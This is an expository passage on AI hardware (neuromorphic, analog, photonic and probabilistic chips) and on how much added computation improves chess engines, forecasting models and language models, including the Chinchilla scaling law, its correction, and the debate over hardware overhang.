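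On the chip, they set each neuron's threshold to 1 and made its potential return to zero before the next image. A neuron with these settings carries nothing over from one moment to the next, so it does the same calculation as an ordinary neuron whose fixed function is a step from 0 to 1. So IBM answered LeCun by making a spiking chip behave like a conventional network with very coarse numbers. The team also considered representing finer values with firing rates, but found that single spikes gave the best accuracy for a given amount of energy.

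A step function makes training difficult because its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, so the backward pass carries no error signal. Esser and colleagues replaced the true slope with an approximation, max(0, 1 − |r|), where r is the neuron's rescaled sum. A neuron with r = 0.3 gets a slope of 0.7, and one with r = 2 gets a slope of zero. Neurons near their threshold, where a small change might flip the output, therefore pass the error back to earlier layers.

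The coarse weights raised a similar difficulty, since a weight that must be −1, 0 or 1 can't change by 0.001. During training, the program kept a precise hidden value for each weight and adjusted that, while the network used a rounded version. The rounded weight changed from 0 to 1 when the hidden value reached 0.6 and returned to 0 when it fell to 0.4. This gap stopped the weight from flipping back and forth when the hidden value was near 0.5. A hidden value starting at zero would need 600 steps of 0.001 in the same direction to change the rounded weight.

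The team did all this training on GPUs and used TrueNorth only to run the finished networks. They tested it on eight standard datasets. The results for one chip come from real hardware. The best results use up to eight chips, which the team simulated because the equipment for connecting them was not ready.

| Dataset | Best conventional result (%) | One chip (%) | Best TrueNorth result (%) | Frames a second, one chip | Power, one chip (mW) |
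|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 91.7 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 1,249 | 204 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 65.4 | 55.6 | 65.5 | 1,526 | 208 |
| House numbers | 98.1 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 2,526 | 257 |
| German traffic signs | 99.5 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 1,615 | 201 |
| Company logos | 93.7 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 1,775 | 172 |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.0 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 1,539 | 26 |
| Speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 2,610 | 143 |
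| Speech sounds, no boundaries | 72.1 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 2,107 | 166 |

These scores are respectable for weights with only three possible values, but some are further behind conventional networks than they look. On CIFAR-10, one TrueNorth chip misclassified 16.6 percent of the images, twice as many as the best conventional network in the table. Both networks were trained without mirrored or shifted copies of the images. Kaiming He's team had already reduced the error to 6.4 percent by training with such copies. Adding chips improved the scores on every dataset, so more hardware did raise performance directly once a suitable algorithm existed.

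The main attraction was low energy use. One chip used about 0.16 millijoules per CIFAR-10 image. The figure leaves out the camera, the first layer (which turned pixels into spikes) and communication with the chip. Esser and colleagues also gave no energy figures for the conventional networks in the comparison, so their results do not show how much energy the chip saved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, William Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, said that any energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Nvidia sells competing chips, but the table supports his point that TrueNorth's networks were less accurate.

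TrueNorth is good evidence for the view that a new machine goes unused until someone finds algorithms for it. According to *REMODEL*, spiking chips had great difficulty running convolutional networks until Esser's team and others supplied methods. However, the missing algorithm was a modified form of backpropagation, not a new theory of learning. The timing also fits Hooker's argument about ideas that suit the available hardware. IBM specified the chip in 2011, before convolutional networks became dominant, and people later judged it by how well it ran them.

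By 2017 more than 130 users at over 40 universities and research centres had access to TrueNorth. But Steve Furber, who led the rival SpiNNaker project at Manchester, told IEEE Spectrum that no widely used application ran better on a brain-inspired chip than on the alternatives. Moving networks onto TrueNorth was still hard. The discovery that neural networks tolerate low precision had rescued TrueNorth, but it also helped its competitors. Chipmakers could fill an ordinary digital chip with simple 8-bit multipliers, as Google did with its Tensor Processing Unit, and programmers could keep most of their existing software.

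### Multiplying inside the memory

In-memory chips save energy in a different way, by storing each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. One kind of cell uses phase-change material, which conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Pulses of heat can set its conductance anywhere between those extremes.

The cells sit in a grid. A voltage on each row represents an input, and the current out of each column represents an output. The current through each cell equals its conductance times the row's voltage, and the currents from the cells in a column add up. A grid with a million cells therefore computes a million products and their sums at once.

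The small layer from the optical example, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, also works here. Let 0.1 volts stand for an input of 1 and 100 microsiemens (the unit of conductance) for a weight of 1. The first neuron's weights, 0.72 and 0.46, become cells of 72 and 46 microsiemens, and the second neuron's weights, 0.04 and 0.72, become cells of 4 and 72. The inputs are 0.1 and 0.05 volts, so the currents are:

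first column: 72 × 0.1 + 46 × 0.05 = 9.5 microamps

second column: 4 × 0.1 + 72 × 0.05 = 4.0 microamps

If 10 microamps stand for 1, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.40, the same as before. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers represent a negative weight with a pair of cells and subtract one cell's current from the other's.

Many engineers thought neural networks and analog circuits were a natural match. *Implementation of multilayer perceptron network with highly uniform passive memristive crossbar circuits* describes digital arithmetic as an unnatural way to imitate networks that are noisy and redundant anyway, and predicts that analog circuits will approach the energy efficiency of the brain. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, the historian George Dyson (2015) went further, writing that machines that actually think are more likely to be analog than digital.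 But he allowed that the analog process might run on digital components, so his prediction does not favour any particular kind of chip.

Analog cells are imprecise, which matters much more for training than for inference. Suppose that writing to a cell typically misses the target by 1 microsiemens. In the example above, that is an error of 0.01 in a weight, which will rarely change the label the network gives a photograph. But a training step of 0.001 should change the conductance by only 0.1 microsiemens, a tenth of the writing error. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the intended change and the typical accumulated error are both 10 microsiemens, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps.

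Phase-change cells also drift. After the chip writes a value, the conductance falls roughly as t^(−ν), where t is the time since writing and ν is a small number that differs from cell to cell. One day after writing, a cell with ν = 0.04 has 63 percent of the conductance it had at one second, and a cell with ν = 0.06 has 51 percent. Because the rates differ, the weights change relative to one another, which gradually changes the function the network computes. The chip's electronics could fully correct the outputs with a single multiplication only if every cell drifted at the same rate.

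Training steps too small to register in a noisy analog cell can be added up in ordinary digital memory, which holds the precise values, as with TrueNorth's hidden weights. The chip then rewrites the analog cell only when the total change is large enough to survive the noise. This works, but it brings back some of the memory traffic that the analog chip was meant to avoid.

### Training with the device's own errors

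A team can also train the network digitally and copy the finished weights to the chip, as Shen and his colleagues did in the vowel experiment. The digital simulation never matches the device exactly, and the mismatch grows from layer to layer. Training entirely on the device avoids this mismatch because the outputs come from the hardware itself, but the device usually cannot run the backward pass.

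Physics-aware training, which Logan Wright and his colleagues published in 2022, combines the two. *Multidimensional photonic computing* (Bente, Taheriniya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the physical device runs the forward pass and a computer simulates the backward pass. The method measures the error from the device's real output and uses the simulation only to decide which way to move each weight.

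For example, suppose a device should multiply an input by a weight w, but a fault makes every result 20 percent too large. The input is 1 and the correct output is 0.6. Training in simulation gives w = 0.6, but the real device then produces 0.72, which is 0.12 too high. Physics-aware training uses this measured error to adjust w. The simulation underestimates how much a change in w affects the output, but it correctly shows that lowering w lowers the output, so the program might reduce w by half the error, to 0.54. The device now produces 0.648. After another step, w is 0.516 and the output is 0.619. Further steps bring w close to 0.5, where the device gives the correct output.

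Wright and his colleagues used the method to train a vibrating plate, a simple electronic circuit and a beam of laser light to classify data, though none of these had been built as a neural network. The method needs a simulation accurate enough to indicate roughly which way to adjust each weight. It corrects only faults that stay the same from run to run. The network can learn to be less sensitive to random noise, but the noise remains.

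Like the IBM team's method, physics-aware training is an algorithm invented for unusual hardware. Both change the rule that adjusts the weights, so neither is a case of running an unchanged algorithm on a new machine. Both also only bring the device closer to the accuracy a digital computer already has.

### IBM's forecast of three stages

*The future of hardware is AI* (December 2017) describes three stages that IBM expected. GPUs and specialised digital chips would come first, and lower precision would help them sustain an improvement by a factor of 2.5 a year until at least 2022. Analog devices that compute in memory would keep up that pace until about 2026. Quantum computers would follow and might offer entirely new approaches. At that rate, the improvement would be about a hundredfold over five years and nearly 4,000-fold over nine.

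IBM had laboratory hardware for the later stages. Its researchers had just demonstrated in-memory computing with a million phase-change devices, and the US Air Force was testing an array of 64 IBM TrueNorth chips that used only 10 watts. IBM also had a prototype quantum computer with 50 qubits.

The first stage went largely as IBM expected, except that it did not end. Makers of digital chips reduced precision from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and in some cases to 4, and developers still train the leading AI systems of 2026 on such chips. Analog devices did not take over in 2022, and quantum computers are not ready to take over from them. The forecast was right that networks could tolerate less precise arithmetic, but digital chips could exploit this more easily than analog ones. (IBM did not say exactly what would improve 2.5 times a year, which makes the rate itself hard to check.)

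Forecasts for spiking chips fared no better. In 2017, optimists told IEEE Spectrum that commercial products for server farms might arrive within two years. Furber said he was 80 percent confident that low-power components for phones would arrive within five. Phones did start running neural networks themselves in that period, but mostly on small digital circuits that don't use spikes.

### The chips of the mid-2020s

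IBM dropped spikes in its next major design, NorthPole, which it introduced in 2023. NorthPole does ordinary low-precision arithmetic in 256 cores and, like TrueNorth, keeps the weights on the chip beside the circuits that use them. It ran a 50-layer ResNet about 22 times faster than a GPU made with the same generation of transistors, using a twenty-fifth of the energy. But it holds only 224 megabytes. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4,000 megabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least 18 chips. By 2025 IBM had put 288 NorthPole chips in a rack to run models of that size. NorthPole only does inference, so other machines still have to train the models.

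Intel has stayed with spiking neurons. Its Hala Point system, from 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with a total of 1.15 billion neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel claims more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt on conventional deep networks, against 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200 in the comparison by Meyer and his colleagues. Intel measured its figure on a test network after removing most of the connections, so the advantage may not carry over to the dense networks most developers use. Spiking chips should do best when activity is sparse. *Making BREAD* points out that how much a brain-inspired chip saves depends on the application, and gives the example of a TrueNorth system that recognised hand gestures on less than a watt.

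Analog in-memory chips remain at an earlier stage of development. In 2025 IBM researchers retrained two small language models with simulated analog noise so that the models would learn to tolerate it. The retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. This is encouraging for inference, although the noise was simulated and the retraining ran on conventional chips.

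Probabilistic chips use randomness to compute. Their basic unit, the p-bit, switches at random between −1 and +1. Its input I sets the probability of +1, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2I)), or 50 percent for an input of 0 and 88 percent for an input of 1. If each p-bit's input is a bias plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' values, the network produces samples from the Boltzmann distribution. It does in hardware what Gibbs sampling does in software, and it works at room temperature, whereas a quantum annealer needs refrigeration.

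Such a chip could speed up RBM training without any new algorithm, but few people still use RBMs, and on a large one the chip would get stuck just as Gibbs sampling does. In 2025 the American start-up Extropic proposed avoiding this problem with a chain of simpler models, each of which removes a little noise from an image. The company estimated that such a chip could match a GPU on an image-generation test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate comes from simulations and a model of the chip's power use, and the test used small pictures of clothing, which are far simpler than the images commercial generators produce.

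## What an unchanged learning method gains from more computation

If a new chip had none of these faults and ran existing methods a thousand times faster, a trained photo-labelling network would gain only speed. A chess program would also play better, because it could look further ahead in the same time. Direct gains are also easiest to measure in chess, since anyone can vary a program's computing time without changing the program.

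### Doubling a chess program's speed

A conventional chess program works through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. If every position offered ten moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean scoring a million, as Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Good programs skip most moves, but each extra move of lookahead still multiplies the work.

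Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76 percent.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had his chess program Belle play twenty-game matches against copies of itself that looked further ahead. The version that looked three moves ahead scored only four points against the one that looked four ahead. He estimated that doubling a program's speed raised its rating by about 100 points, but found that the gain shrank once the rating passed 2,000.

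Houdini 3, a program from 2013, shows the same decline over a much wider range. In one test it played against a copy of itself that could examine only half as many positions for each move:

| Positions examined per move | Gain from the doubling (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1,024,000 to 2,048,000 | 93 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

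Increasing the number of positions roughly a thousandfold, from 4,000 to about 4 million, added some 1,600 rating points. If the program's final rating was about 3,200, which is a guess, it rose from the level of an ordinary club player to well above any human. Each doubling gained about 13 percent less than the one before. If that continued, another thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add only about 400 points. Both gains are probably overstated, because matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the difference between them.

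The program Stockfish 8 gained even less at the top of its range, 14 points when its time for a game doubled from 45 to 90 seconds. That test had only 100 games, too few to measure so small a difference well. Gains must eventually shrink, because no program can play better than perfectly.

A chess program gets these gains while playing, so faster inference also improves its play. Since 2024, many language models have worked similarly, writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A chip that is useless for training can still improve these models' answers.

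### Old programs on new computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how fast a computer needed to be to beat Garry Kasparov with a modern chess program, Stockfish 8. He limited the number of positions the program could examine and estimated which old computer each limit corresponded to. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 486 processor sold in 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

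In this comparison, better algorithms improved play about as much as ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The advantage shrank on even older machines, because a very slow computer can do little with any algorithm. Programs that score positions with a large neural network also lost more playing strength on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor.

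Running an old program on a new computer answers a different question, because it shows what the hardware would have done alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for such a test in 2021 and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing one, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried to measure how much computation an old chess engine needs to match a newer one. He first matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much. He then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, which were closer in strength. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. Good home processors had become only about eight times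 faster in those years, so hardware alone would not have closed the gap.

With eight times the computation (three doublings), the old version gained 189 points. That is half the 379-point gap on a rating list that compares many programs, but only 30 percent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke credited hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the progress. The upper end fits better with his other result, that five doublings close the whole gap. The last two doublings would then have to gain 190 points on the rating list or 442 in Stockfish's tests, and later doublings usually gain less than earlier ones. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in serious play.

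In 2013, a computer 32 times as fast would have improved performance as much as eight years of work on the program. A thousandfold speed-up would have improved it more, though each doubling would have added less than the one before.

### Forecasts, proteins and oil wells

Neil Thompson and his colleagues at MIT and the University of Brasília looked for the same pattern in other fields. They collected records of how much computation successive systems had used and how well each performed:

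| Field | Gain from ten times the computation | Variation in performance that computation accounts for (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94 |
| Predicted shapes of proteins (scored from 0 to 100) | 6.7 points | 87 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85 |

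In each field, performance improved by a roughly constant amount every time computation grew tenfold. A thousandfold speed-up is three such steps, so if these trends continued, three-day forecasts would improve by one degree Fahrenheit and protein predictions by 20 points. At least the trend in BP's success rate has to flatten, because three steps would raise the rate by an impossible 129 percentage points.

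Part of these gains came from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues compared different systems over decades, and the systems that used more computation usually had better algorithms too. In a statistical fit, any improvement that arrived at the same time as more computation is counted as an effect of computation. The protein data come from only five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold and its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2. In Go, a new search method brought a large improvement in 2006.

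They defend the causal claim with experiments within each field. The American weather agency NOAA, for example, can let its forecasting program run for two hours instead of the usual one to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. Because the program is unchanged, weather forecasting provides the best evidence of a direct gain outside games. The program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their length, width and height takes about eight times the computation. With a thousand times the computation, each side could be a tenth as long.

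### A formula for language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The usual measure of its error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14 percent.

DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out how the loss depends on each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

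L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about three times as many, for a total of about 6ND FLOP.

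The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its size penalty was 0.08 and its data penalty was 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. With a hundred times the computation, the team could have multiplied the parameters and the data by ten each. That would have cut the size penalty to 0.04 and the data penalty to 0.09, for a predicted loss of 1.81.

If no more text had been available, all the extra computation would have gone into parameters. The size penalty would have fallen to 0.02, but the data penalty would have stayed at 0.16, which gives 1.87. Even with unlimited computation, the loss could not have fallen below 1.85 on the same text. (The formula assumes that the model sees almost all its text only once. Further passes through the text might help a little, but the formula does not cover them.)

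### A correction that changes the comparison

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The DeepMind team's fitting program stopped before it found the best constants because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the results worse, raising the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

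The table gives the loss under both sets of constants, starting from Chinchilla:

| Computation and how it is used | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla as trained | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 times, parameters and data both tenfold | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 100 times, parameters only | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 times, parameters and data both 32-fold | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 times, parameters only | 1.86 | 1.90 |
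| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The correction makes a shortage of text look less serious. With the original constants, a hundredfold speed-up without new text gives only about half the improvement that it gives with new text, compared with about three quarters with the corrected constants. The improvement without new text is about 0.07 in both cases, but new text adds less under the corrected formula.

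A further tenfold speed-up without new text would lower the loss by only about 0.01 under either set of constants. The full benefit of a thousandfold speed-up would require about 44 trillion tokens. On the original constants, it would raise the typical probability of the right token from about 14 to 17 percent, while a perfect model would reach 18.5 percent.

The formula is more reliable as a guide to dividing a budget than as a forecast. At Chinchilla's scale, the corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the DeepMind team used, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the team's advice on this division robust. But the best division depends on the text. For a budget close to Chinchilla's, the original formula gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters, while a fit to another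 collection of web pages in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gave 70 billion.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that predictions of the loss itself get worse the further they go beyond the experiments. The DeepMind team's main tests used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Chinchilla needed about 200 times as much. The thousandfold row of the table therefore assumes about 200,000 times as much computation as the largest of those tests, so its second decimal place is unreliable.

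The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget does not include the cost of running the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio implies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A company that received a thousandfold speed-up might use part of it to make answers cheaper rather than better.

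### Loss is not ability

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as much text. The two took about the same amount of computation to train. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 more than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points better than Gopher.

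The improvement varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Gopher (% correct) | Chinchilla (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual physics | 49.4 | 67.2 |
| High-school chemistry | 47.8 | 58.1 |
| US foreign policy | 81.0 | 92.0 |
| Machine learning | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Econometrics | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| College mathematics | 37.0 | 32.0 |

Some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so the small declines may be chance. The large gains in physics and chemistry are harder to dismiss, and nobody could have read them off the formula. (Chinchilla's training also used a slightly better version of the rule that adjusts the weights, so not all of its advantage came from the extra text.)

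The loss is an average over every token, and only a few tokens may matter for a given skill. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, ten are answers to sums. If a model raises the probability it gives those answers from 10 percent to 90 percent, it has learned to do the sums, but its average loss falls by only 0.02. The loss would fall by about the same amount if the model learned no arithmetic but raised the probability it gave every correct token by 2 percent. So although the predicted drop from 1.94 to 1.78 means that a thousandfold speed-up would improve the model, it can't be used to predict what the model would be able to do.

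### A network from 1989 on a laptop from 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It was one of the earliest practical uses of a network that learned all its weights by backpropagation. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of course notebooks, explains that people set some of the weights in earlier networks by hand. The 1989 network had 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 images for three days on a workstation.

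Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 and described the results in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original images had probably been lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. The network misread 4.09 percent of the test digits, compared with 5.0 percent in 1989, but the difference probably comes from the new images and small details that Karpathy had to guess. The faster training did not itself improve accuracy. Karpathy also tried many more passes through the same images, which made little difference.

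He then added newer methods one after another, and separately tried a larger training set:

| Version | Passes through the data | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, 7,291 images | 23 | 4.09 |
| With a newer measure of error | 23 | 4.38 |
| And a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.59 |
| And randomly shifted images | 60 | 2.19 |
| And dropout and rectifiers | 80 | 1.59 |
| 1989 method, 50,000 images | 100 | 2.74 |
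| All the newer methods, 50,000 images | Not stated | 1.25 |

Dropout switches off some neurons at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Together, the newer methods removed about 60 percent of the errors. They needed almost four times as much training, so LeCun's team could have used them in 1989 if it had waited twelve days for the result.

The larger training set removed about a third of the errors without any new method. Training on it took about 30 times as much computation as the original run, which would have taken three months on the workstation but only 45 minutes on the laptop. Here a faster computer helps an unchanged algorithm, but only if another 43,000 labelled digits are available.

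Karpathy kept the network about the same size, so his experiment gives little evidence about the gain from more parameters. He expected further improvement to need a larger network and therefore a faster computer. The IDSIA team's digit networks support this, since their errors fell by more than a quarter as the number of weights grew ninefold. Three decades of research on ever faster machines produced the newer methods, so some of their benefit came indirectly from hardware.

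### A trillion times more computation

A much larger speed-up might make possible some abilities that a thousandfold one does not. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asked readers to imagine that every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with matching improvements in memory and connections. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Around 2020, training a leading system such as the language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. In this scenario, the same project could have used 10³⁵ FLOP.

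Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who studied AI forecasting for the Center on Long-Term Risk, described five things that people might have built:

- A game-playing network as large as a human brain, which would practise on 30,000 video games and also learn to predict text and video.
- A transformer with 10¹⁷ parameters, with many copies working together like the staff of an organisation. Repeated rounds of selection would keep the organisations that did best.
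- A simulated world in which intelligent creatures might evolve.
- Engineering software that would try a thousand variations of a design over a thousand generations, and test each variation in a more detailed simulation that used a million times as much computation.
- Detailed simulations of a human brain. Scanners could not supply all the details, so the program would fill them in at random and search through 10 billion versions for one that behaved intelligently.

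He then asked how likely it was that one of these projects, or another like them, would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He answered 90 percent, and would have said 99 percent if he had ignored other people's doubts.

Applying the Hoffmann formula to the giant transformer means extrapolating far beyond the data it was fitted to. With 10¹⁷ parameters and 10¹⁷ training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.70, almost the lowest possible. But this would take about 70,000 times as much data as Chinchilla used. Kokotajlo proposed using all the world's video and audio as well as its text. With only Chinchilla's text, the loss would stay at about 1.85, so without more data a trillionfold speed-up would reduce the loss hardly more than a thousandfold one. The projects that learn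 from games or simulations avoid this limit because they generate their own data.

One critic complained that the post's enormous numbers have no connection to results. Kokotajlo imagined running each organisation of transformers for 100 million steps, but nobody knows whether such an organisation would achieve more in 100 million steps than in 10,000. Kokotajlo later conceded that the formulas for loss might stop holding, and suggested that something like this had happened to an older kind of language network.

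His thought experiment also mixes direct and indirect gains, because the researchers in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* have five years to use the new machines and would surely invent things. Most of the five projects depend on some form of trial and error, which people already knew how to program but never had enough computation to run on this scale. If any of them worked, it would show that enough computation can substitute for an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

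MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the broader forecasting method behind such estimates in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The work he criticized included Moravec's comparison with the brain and a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and Kokotajlo designed his question to fit into her model.

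Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use power differently from brains, and he thought the same was true of computation. He also expected the systems that succeeded to depend on discoveries nobody had made yet. If so, the amount of computation that 2020 methods would need is a poor guide to when AI will arrive.

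This is a good objection to using the brain as a benchmark, and it applies to Kokotajlo's brain-sized game-playing network. It applies less to his engineering software, which doesn't depend on any comparison with a brain. Yudkowsky also didn't deny that more computation can make up for some missing knowledge. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether anyone can estimate how much computation that would take.

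### Repeating evolution

Evolution is the extreme case of an algorithm that needs no understanding of intelligence. Moravec and others argued that if blind variation and selection produced human minds, engineers should be able to produce them too, and that with enough computation they could run the process again.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They raised two problems, cost and luck.

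Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* estimates the computation needed to simulate neurons through a billion years of evolution, assuming that about 10²⁵ are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals. To finish in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total.

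Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP lies within this range but is still a million times the budget in Kokotajlo's scenario. A thousandfold speed-up of the computers that trained GPT-3 would fall short of it by a factor of 10¹⁵. Kokotajlo hoped to reduce the computation by a factor of a million by guiding the process. His simulation would start with large-brained land animals, reward them for solving puzzles, and remove biological obstacles such as the size of the birth canal. That might work, but people would have to design such a world, and nobody knows how much computation their guidance would save.

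The problem of luck arises because everyone who asks about evolution lives on a planet where it produced intelligence. If that happened on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that a second run would work, and a simulation might have to repeat the whole process an enormous number of times.

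Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that intelligence evolved on Earth through more than luck. Octopuses and crows, for example, evolved the ability to solve problems separately from apes, which suggests that this step at least is not extraordinarily rare. Such examples can't show how hard the last steps to human intelligence were, since those happened only once. The strength of this evidence also depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

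### When machines are waiting for software

So far the question has been what more hardware does for an existing algorithm. Hardware overhang is the opposite case, in which the machines exist before the algorithm. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for them. As soon as one such system existed, there could be a large number. If the software came first, while the hardware to run it was still expensive, the early systems would be rare. (Hippke used the term more loosely, for any case in which better algorithms could do more with existing computers.)

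Systems that take much more computation to train than to run are likely to produce an overhang. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If training lasted 90 days, the same machines, performing operations at the same rate, could generate about 540,000 tokens a second with the finished model, enough for 54,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. In practice the number would be lower, because moving the weights in and out of memory takes time.

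If a developer used a thousandfold speed-up to train a much more capable model, it would then own enough hardware to run many copies of that model, even if nobody else had such hardware. If the developer instead used the speed-up to run an existing model, it could run a thousand times as many copies, but each copy alone would be no more capable than before.

An overhang also requires that the new algorithm run on the old machines. Hippke noted that some neural networks need GPUs, or more memory than older computers can hold, so older computers can't run them. If powerful AI depended on a new kind of device, the overhang would be small until factories had produced enough of them.

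Whether quantum, optical or brain-inspired machines would create an overhang therefore depends largely on how many people buy for other uses before good learning algorithms exist for them. Gamers had bought millions of GPUs by the time researchers found that GPUs could train deep networks, so the software had plenty of machines to run on. A few quantum computers in research laboratories would not create an overhang, however fast they were. An optical chip might create one if companies had already installed it in large numbers for telecommunications or graphics when someone found a way to train networks on it.

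## How much of the progress since 2012 came from hardware

Miles Brundage and Robin Hanson both compared the contributions of hardware and algorithms using figures from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace examined programs that solve logic problems, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

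In chess, for example, the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. To estimate how much of this rise came from hardware, Grace looked for evidence of how many points an unchanged program gains from a faster computer. She credited the rest to software. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling is worth 50 points, hardware accounts for 25 of the 50 points a year.

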